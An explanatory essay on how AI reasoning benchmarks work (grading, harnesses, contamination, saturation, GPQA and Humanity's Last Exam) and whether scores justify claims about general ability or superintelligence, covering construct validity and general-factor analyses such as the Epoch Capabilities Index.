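# Reasoning Benchmarks and Superintelligence: What Test Scores Show and Whether They Are a Sound Research Target

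## What are reasoning benchmarks, and what is superintelligence?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks in a reasoning benchmark require several steps of inference, and their answers are usually easy to check. Most systems tested today are large language models. Developers train these programs to predict text, using enormous collections of it, and then train them further to solve problems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers and commentators often treat high scores on the hardest benchmarks as steps toward it.

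Benchmark results have changed the course of AI research before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, which contributed to a loss of interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, started the deep-learning boom.

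### How a benchmark works

Here is an invented test item. Four lamps stand in a row, all off. Each lamp has a switch that flips it and its immediate neighbours, turning lit lamps off and unlit ones on. What is the smallest number of presses that leaves only the leftmost lamp lit? The answer is three (the first, third and fourth switches). Pressing a switch twice has no effect and the order doesn't matter, so there are sixteen possible combinations of switches, and only this one works.

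To run the item, a tester sends the text to a model, which writes out some reasoning and a final answer. A grading program then compares that answer with the key and awards a point if it is correct. If the benchmark has a hundred such puzzles, and model A solves 71 while model B solves 64, A ranks above B. But if the two models' mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so another hundred puzzles of the same kind might reverse the order.

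A model's score depends partly on how its answers are graded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Other testers use a second language model to grade answers, so that "3" and "three presses" count as the same answer. The number of attempts also affects the score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and on closely related versions of the same prompt.

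The harness is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during the test. If the harness lets the model run code, the model can solve the lamp puzzle by writing a short program that tries all sixteen combinations. The harness also affects scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% with no tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and help managing long stretches of work. The effort a tester allows can matter even more. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester that combines nine benchmarks into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 35 points on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

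A published item may not stay useful for long. Once the lamp puzzle and its solution are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall "three" without working anything out. Researchers call this problem contamination. Benchmark designers respond with hidden test sets, which are items or answers they never publish. Humanity's Last Exam released its 2,500 questions but held back a private set to detect models that did suspiciously better on the public ones. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private tests or held-out answers. Models with search tools can also look up answers during a test. When Anthropic tested its model on Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocked pages known to discuss the exam, had a second model read the transcripts for signs of looked-up answers, and regraded confirmed cases as wrong.

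A score means little without a comparison, which is usually a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The group matters because mathematics students given ten minutes on the lamp puzzle would set a very different baseline from passers-by given one minute.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, and found that at least one model scored 80% or above on 27 of them. That is a loose threshold for saturation, since many tests still separate models above 80%, but the 25 benchmarks on which no model reached it were mostly recent, with 60% dating from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Deveci and Ataman also noticed that developers tend to stop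 reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it.

### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability, but people disagree about how broad it must be, how good, and compared with whom. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out abilities that nobody is paid for. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades generality and performance separately. On its performance scale, a "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. By these measures, the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only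 "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

Definitions of superintelligence vary along the same lines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term common, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The top level of Morris and colleagues' DeepMind scale requires only that a system outperform every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, by any margin. A system slightly better than the best specialist in each field would therefore count as superintelligent on that scale, but arguably not by Bostrom's or Good's definition. One could also set a much higher bar by comparing the system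 with a whole research community, which can do things that no single member could.

Human baselines usually come from a modest number of specialists with limited time. A model that beats them has met something like the "competent" or "expert" standard on those tasks, but the result doesn't show how it compares with the best person alive.

### From chess to Humanity's Last Exam

Chess was an early stand-in for intelligence as a whole. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose hardware. It could do nothing else, and most researchers concluded that strong chess does not require general intelligence.

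Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The designers planned to pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a shortcut that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, could do no better than chance. People score around 95%, and it seemed that a machine would need common sense about objects and human motives, not just brute calculation, to do as well.

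*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems beat the test. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system built on a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had passed 90%. The paper, some of whose authors helped create the challenge, concludes that its defeat did not settle whether machines had common sense. Simple word association was enough to solve nearly 14% of the sentences (people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees), and the models' results dropped considerably when other researchers tightened the format and scoring. Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to devise tricks for one narrow type of sentence. The paper also relies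 on mistakes made by language models in 2022, which are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Its argument against the test itself is stronger, because a system could score 90% with or without common sense.

Designers then turned to expert knowledge. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in late 2023, consists of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would give 25%. Testers mostly use the Diamond subset, 198 questions that experts tended to answer correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

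GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. labindex.pages.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists June 2026 scores of 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 93.5% for GPT-5.5. It gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, and much of the gap between that and 65% comes from how the designers chose the subset. The site also cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be about sixteen questions, more than the roughly twelve that a model scoring 94.1% gets wrong, so small differences between the leading models are now almost no evidence of how well they understand science. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

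*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to create a benchmark that was again difficult for leading models. It gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in over a hundred subjects, from category theory to hummingbird tendons, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best. A question went on to human review only if leading models failed it. Over 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, and 2,500 made the final public exam. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that these scores were low partly by design, because they had selected questions that models got wrong.

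The latest scores depend on the version of the exam and the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which announces its newest models, reports a top score of 74.2% with tools. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. Much of the exam's remaining difficulty is therefore in knowing specialised facts, so further gains will partly measure memory.

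Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do autonomous research or was AGI.

### The classic recipe and its end

GPQA followed the pattern of most reasoning benchmarks of its time. The tasks were text only, the answers were easy to grade, an expert needed a few hours at most, and experts still did better than AI. Tests of this kind are comparatively cheap and quick to make. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called this approach obsolete on 5 May 2026, with GPQA as the prime example, because models had saturated so many such tests in science, mathematics and coding that experts could no longer be expected to do better.

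Later results mostly support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of puzzle tests. CritPt v2 consists of 70 research-level physics questions, and at its launch seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed those 30, and the top score on the rest is 72%. HLE-Diamond is not saturated either, so "obsolete" is a little strong. A designer can still make a text-only exam that separates the leading models, but probably not one that will do so for as long as GPQA did.

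Epoch AI advises benchmark designers to give up at least one ingredient. They can add pictures. When Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit and asked in which step of the manual each part first appears, the top models got around 40% right. Designers can also lengthen the task, for instance to a series of card games in which a player should improve from one game to the next. They can accept output that is hard to grade, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for people. Or they can pose problems that no human has solved, as long as a program can check the solutions. All of these options take more time and money than another short-answer exam, and unsolved problems have no human score to compare against.

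### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who cites a high score as a step toward superintelligence may mean that the score shows general ability, so that a model that solves the lamp puzzles can also handle very different problems. This claim is about what the model can do now, and it is false if the model does well on the test but badly elsewhere.

Scores might support forecasts even if each test measures something narrow, provided the trends are regular enough. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on their exam by the end of that year, and by the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had scored above 50% without tools. But forecasting an exam score is much easier than forecasting what a model with that score will be able to do in a laboratory or an office.

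Valid scores and accurate forecasts would not establish that research should use reasoning benchmarks to pursue superintelligence, because that is a claim about what people ought to do. Someone who fully trusts the scores might want the work to slow down for that reason. Whether the aim is sound depends on whether superintelligence is worth the risk and whether training models to do well on checkable problems is a good way to achieve it.

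## When does a test score justify a claim about general ability?

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on GPQA Diamond correctly, and a journalist concludes that it can do PhD-level science, or even that AGI is close. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four claims, each broader than the last:

1. The model's answers to these questions were right.
2. The model would do about as well on similar questions.
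3. The model has the ability that people say the test measures, such as scientific reasoning.
4. The model has general ability, so it would also do well on tasks quite unlike the test.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the answers were right, a tester needs a sound answer key and careful grading. To extend the result to similar questions, the tester needs a large enough sample, and ideally new questions from the same kind of writers. A claim about scientific reasoning needs a definition of scientific reasoning, tasks that cover it, and results outside the test that a good scientific reasoner should achieve. A claim about general ability needs success on many different kinds of task, including some the developers did not train the model for.

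The evidence usually supports generalizing from a test score to similar questions, but not to the ability the test is named for. A formula can estimate how far a sample of questions might mislead, and researchers can pay for new questions. But checking whether a test measures reasoning requires first deciding what reasoning is, and people disagree about that.

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to test intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call such traits constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait or ability that its users say it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, rather than of the test itself. They write the inference as

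M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. One GPQA score may be enough to conclude that a model answers hard chemistry questions better than its rival, but not that it could do a chemist's job, because the second conclusion needs many more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

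Freiesleben and Zezulka try this on ImageNet, where the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. On other new image sets, scores also dropped a lot while the ranking stayed stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that ImageNet scores show how often a model will misclassify images in general. They accept the weaker claim that models with better ImageNet scores tend to be better at classifying images, which is enough for tracking progress.

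### Kinds of validity

A test has face validity if it appears, at first glance, to measure what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes the item "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct choice is "not answerable". The item has face validity as a test for gender stereotypes, but a model that picks John may only have failed to notice that the passage doesn't say who is strong.

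A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The American mathematics contest AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark that reuses those problems can't show how well a model handles larger numbers.

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful requests often ranked the models in nearly unrelated orders, so convergence was poor. Discrimination was poor between reasoning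 and knowledge benchmarks, which agreed with each other about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves. The rankings therefore didn't show two separate abilities, though one general ability behind all the scores could also produce this result. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which fits the doubt about Maria and John.

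Desai and colleagues also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model) predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. A "reasoning" score therefore partly measures how well a model handles one style of question.

Criterion validity compares scores with something outside the test that people care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent validity, where the outside measure is taken at the same time as the test, and predictive validity, where it is taken later. For example, on WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting models, the AI model GraphCast beat a leading operational system on several measures. But an energy company planning its backup supply needs estimates of uncertainty, which GraphCast doesn't provide, and GraphCast's longer-range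 forecasts tend to be blurry. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the company can use the ranking as evidence but shouldn't choose a model on that basis alone.

These checks can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural tests, which examine how scores relate to one another, and predictive tests give different results for benchmarks of economically useful work. So calling a benchmark "valid" means little without specifying the kind of validity and the conclusion it is meant to support.

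### From 90% on GPQA Diamond to general ability

A model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond has matched the answer key on about 178 of 198 questions, but the key itself may contain errors. In an essay on NYU's website, one of GPQA's creators explains how the team estimated the error rate. Experts who tried the full collection of questions agreed with the question writer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty. But in a quarter of the disagreements the expert explained their own mistake, which raises the agreement to 74%. For the Diamond subset, the team kept only questions where both experts gave the writer's answer, or where one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Some faulty questions will still have got through, because two people can agree for the wrong reasons.

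According to the essay, a higher score means more correct science only until the score reaches the share of questions that are sound. Beyond that point, a model improves mostly by predicting question writers' mistakes, which is a different skill. If Epoch AI is right that about 8% of the Diamond questions are invalid, the limit is around 92%, just above a score of 90%.

Differences in grading have little effect on GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developer reported 86.4%, a gap within the standard error of 2.6 points. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, and labindex.pages.dev lists it at 94.1%, a difference of fewer than three questions.

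For similar questions there is a formula. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/198) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 86% to 94%. The calculation assumes that the 198 questions are independent draws from one large stock, and that the model has had no contact with them. A small standard error doesn't show that either assumption holds. "Similar" here also means a question that would have survived the designers' filtering.

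In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, the organisation's head of benchmarking, says he is "pretty sure" that models which did well on GPQA Diamond also do well on other questions of the same kind. His claim is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. A developer could test it with new questions made by the same process, since the original set cost only about $120,000 to make.

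An average score can also hide inconsistency between runs. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that even on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, the best model was right every time on only 92.4%. A user who needs the same answer on every run should therefore look at repeated trials as well.

Increasing the number of questions from 198 to 792 would halve the standard error, but it wouldn't strengthen the claim that the model can do PhD-level science. A working scientist picks a problem, designs an experiment, notices that an instrument has drifted and persuades sceptical colleagues. GPQA tests a much narrower skill, choosing among four answers to a question that already has an agreed answer. Even a correct choice doesn't prove that the model worked the problem out in full. One expert who checked a question on quantum computing remarked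 that a solver could have skipped the calculations and eliminated options that failed to meet certain conditions. And because the designers removed questions that divided the experts, the test leaves out the unsettled problems on which researchers spend much of their time.

Whether GPQA measures reasoning is also open to dispute. A question can require both rare knowledge and several steps of inference, and GPQA's creator describes the target as both knowledge and reasoning. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* therefore goes too far in arguing that the test measures highly specific expertise because its designers deliberately chose questions that generalists can't solve. But the total score doesn't show how much of each a model used, so a tester would have to check separately whether the model knows the relevant facts.

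GPQA covers only three sciences, so a high score doesn't by itself justify a claim about general ability. A model could master all three and still be poor at negotiating a contract or running a warehouse. Evidence that it can do those things may well exist, but it has to come from other tasks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

GPQA is one of the more careful benchmarks. Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers in general justify their claims. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, they answered a fixed set of questions about the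 ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

About 78% of the articles defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept. Reasoning, one of the most common targets, was tested in 18.5% of the articles.

Benchmarks often used tasks chosen for convenience. About 12% drew their items only from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most did not support even the claim about similar questions, for which a formula exists.

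Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed, and even an argument that the tasks were realistic counted as evidence. About 35% compared the benchmark with similar benchmarks, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues examine in detail the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that developers used for years to test mathematical reasoning. Its creators wrote fresh problems, had human annotators check them and defined the task clearly. They acknowledged that the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, models did noticeably worse on them, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths,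 but ask for more clarity when people use the result to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

The review's percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most influential ones.

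*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same findings, calling many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. Those are different faults, since a benchmark may measure what its designers intended even if the article presenting it gives readers no reason to believe so. The review shows how often designers omit that justification, but not how many of those benchmarks are invalid.

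### Can any finite test stand for everything?

A more basic objection is that no benchmark, however carefully made, can test general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, whose title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

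Raji and colleagues compare the museum with two benchmarks that many researchers treated as measures of general ability. ImageNet was supposed to cover the visual world, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. For GLUE, a test of "general language understanding" in English, the designers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them to fewer than ten, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Yet in January 2021, when a Microsoft model passed the human baseline on GLUE's successor, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

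Raji and colleagues think adding more tasks wouldn't fix a general benchmark. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and other methods for broader questions, such as deliberately searching for failures or analysing which kinds of error a system makes.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out every exam, since every exam is finite. A pollster can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people by drawing them at random from a list of residents. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, let alone all those that require intelligence, so a benchmark designer can't sample them at random. GLUE's real problem was that its tasks were a sample of what a few researchers found interesting and could license.

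Even a very large set of test questions can miss important capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by a list of capabilities derived from the EU's AI Act. Most of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

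This argument still allows a claim about general ability that rests on many tests of very different kinds, especially if outsiders choose them after the developers have finished training. Each additional kind of task that a model handles makes it less likely that the model does well only on the tasks we happened to pick, though the claim about general ability will always be a matter of degree.

### Why exams work for people

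Society routinely relies on exams that test only some of the abilities a job requires. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can start work, although the exam did not test whether the graduate can follow a phone call, remember last week's meeting or notice that a page is missing from a file. Employers can safely assume these abilities because human abilities usually occur together, and almost everybody who can pass the exam can also do the rest.

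For an AI system, the assumption needs its own evidence. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people read a word like "reasoning" as they would for a person, and infer that the system has the related abilities. Some of these inferences have failed. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro, a model far beyond grade-school maths, still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to have the car cleaned. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham describes a test in which models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. They weren't bad at it, but they improved little, if at all, with practice. A person clever enough to do graduate physics would almost certainly get better after a few games.

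But people also get that GSM8K question wrong, and Burnham reports that such mistakes are increasingly hard to find in models. On SimpleBench, which tests for this kind of trick, models had come close to the average human score. The failure to learn from repeated play is better evidence of a missing ability. We would expect a person with the same exam result to learn this way, and a more careful second reading wouldn't fix the failure.

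An AI can also have abilities that rarely occur together in one person. Skilled people mostly failed GPQA questions outside their own field, whereas the leading models miss only about a dozen of the Diamond questions across biology, physics and chemistry. Someone who interpreted such a model's physics score as they would a person's would underestimate its knowledge of chemistry, and might overestimate how well it learns on the job.

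*Nomological Networks* recommends a remedy that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers write down which other abilities a construct should and shouldn't correlate with, then test whether the scores follow that pattern. For the lamp puzzle, they might predict that a model that really reasons will also solve the puzzle with the lamps in a ring and notice when a target pattern is impossible. Models' scores on different benchmarks do rise together, but Epoch AI notes that this may be because companies are collecting training data for each subject separately. If so, success in those subjects would be a poor guide to performance in others.

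### What an imperfect test can still show

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark may be unfit as a label for a broad capability and still be useful for detecting a real change in a model. The paper therefore rejects the view, which critics of benchmarks sometimes imply, that a test must be either valid or worthless.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models can plan a sound chemistry experiment, and that 90% of those models pass an exam, but so do 40% of the others. A model that passes then has a 69% chance of being able to plan the experiment (0.45 divided by 0.65), up from 50% before the exam. That is too uncertain to rely on the model for chemistry work, but it is a good reason to test this model further before one that failed. Now suppose that models improve at exams until 99% of the capable ones pass and so do 95% of the rest. A pass then raises the estimate only from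 50% to 51%. An exam can therefore go from informative to nearly useless within two years, even if its questions stay the same.

There is also direct evidence that scores carry information beyond the tests that produced them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical model that separates underlying capabilities from results on particular benchmarks. It predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark more accurately than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. Because these predictions were still of benchmark scores, the result gives more support for generalizing to somewhat different questions than to a scientist's daily work.

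A critic who says that GPQA "lacks construct validity" should therefore say which prediction based on the score will fail. The critic might mean that a model scoring 90% will be no better than one scoring 60% at answering the questions chemists ask in an ordinary week, though few critics would probably predict that. The critic might instead mean that the 90% model will do badly if a laboratory puts it in charge of a three-month project. This is much more plausible, and a laboratory could test it. Even if the model did badly, its score would still be useful for choosing a model to answer chemistry questions.

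Anyone who calls a model a PhD-level scientist should likewise say in advance which tasks a PhD-level scientist could do that GPQA doesn't include, and how many of those tasks the model could fail before they would withdraw the description.

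## Do benchmark scores reflect one general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI measured this across 17 benchmarks by comparing how pairs of them rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

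Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, looks for a few hidden dimensions that would account for the correlations among many scores. If one dimension accounts for much of the correlation, statisticians call it a general factor. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), such a factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The share for AI is often higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

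These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, so scores on two benchmarks will correlate strongly if the sample spans those years. The correlation might be much weaker among models released in the same month.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses these correlations to combine many scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index solves a practical problem, which is that models often haven't taken the same tests, and old tests saturate. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula is

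expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A larger a means that scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a shorter range of capability.

Take two invented models and two invented tests:

| | Easy test (D = 130, a = 0.1) | Hard test (D = 150, a = 0.2) |
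|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 140) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (C = 150) | 88% | 50% |

For model A on the easy test, C − D is 10, multiplying by the slope gives 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73.

Now suppose that only A took the easy test and only B took the hard one. The raw scores, 73% and 50%, would put A ahead. Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/a, where p is the score. The result is 140 for A and 150 for B. The index can therefore rank two models that have no test in common.

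Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the program estimates C, D and a together. It works out which tests are harder by comparing the scores of models that took several benchmarks, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve carry little information. For example, on both invented tests, a model at 170 would score 98% and a model at 180 would score just over 99%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

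The formula gives every model a single C whether or not a single ability exists, so the evidence for one comes from how well the resulting numbers predict scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) say that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and that they used one for simplicity. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

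Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, a measure from the evaluator METR of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone. This is encouraging, but the two measures would agree to some extent anyway because both rise from year to year.

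### Why do the scores rise together?

One explanation is that the scores reflect a real common ability. For instance, Epoch AI suggests that gains on the index may come largely from models being able to reason coherently over longer stretches of text, which would improve their performance in mathematics, coding and law at once.

Another possible explanation is that newer models tend to be larger and have more training data, so they may beat older ones on most tests even if the tests share no particular skill.

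Developers could also be improving many domains at once through separate work, such as buying chemistry problems for one team and legal documents for another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world, and calls the one where a common ability drives the scores the "deep" world. It points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

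Some observations could distinguish these explanations. If growth in size or data alone explains the correlations, they should mostly vanish among models of the same size and date. If separate work alone explains them, a model's general score should poorly predict its performance on an unusual task that no developer prepared for. The most direct test would be to train a model further in only one domain and see whether it improves in the others.

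Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer subtracted that trend, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the main dimension fell from 90% to 77%. In this small sample, then, release date accounts for some of the general factor but not all of it.

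Kearns looked at size in a much larger sample, 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025. The models had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted the score from the model's size, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. This lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the common pattern, but a model that does better than expected for its size on one task still tends to do so on others.

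Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Kearns' own analysis lets model size influence the hidden abilities and treats scores as S-shaped rather than straight-line functions of those abilities. It gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

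But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size, and its main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. The three factors may also correlate with one another, so something common to all of them could still exist.

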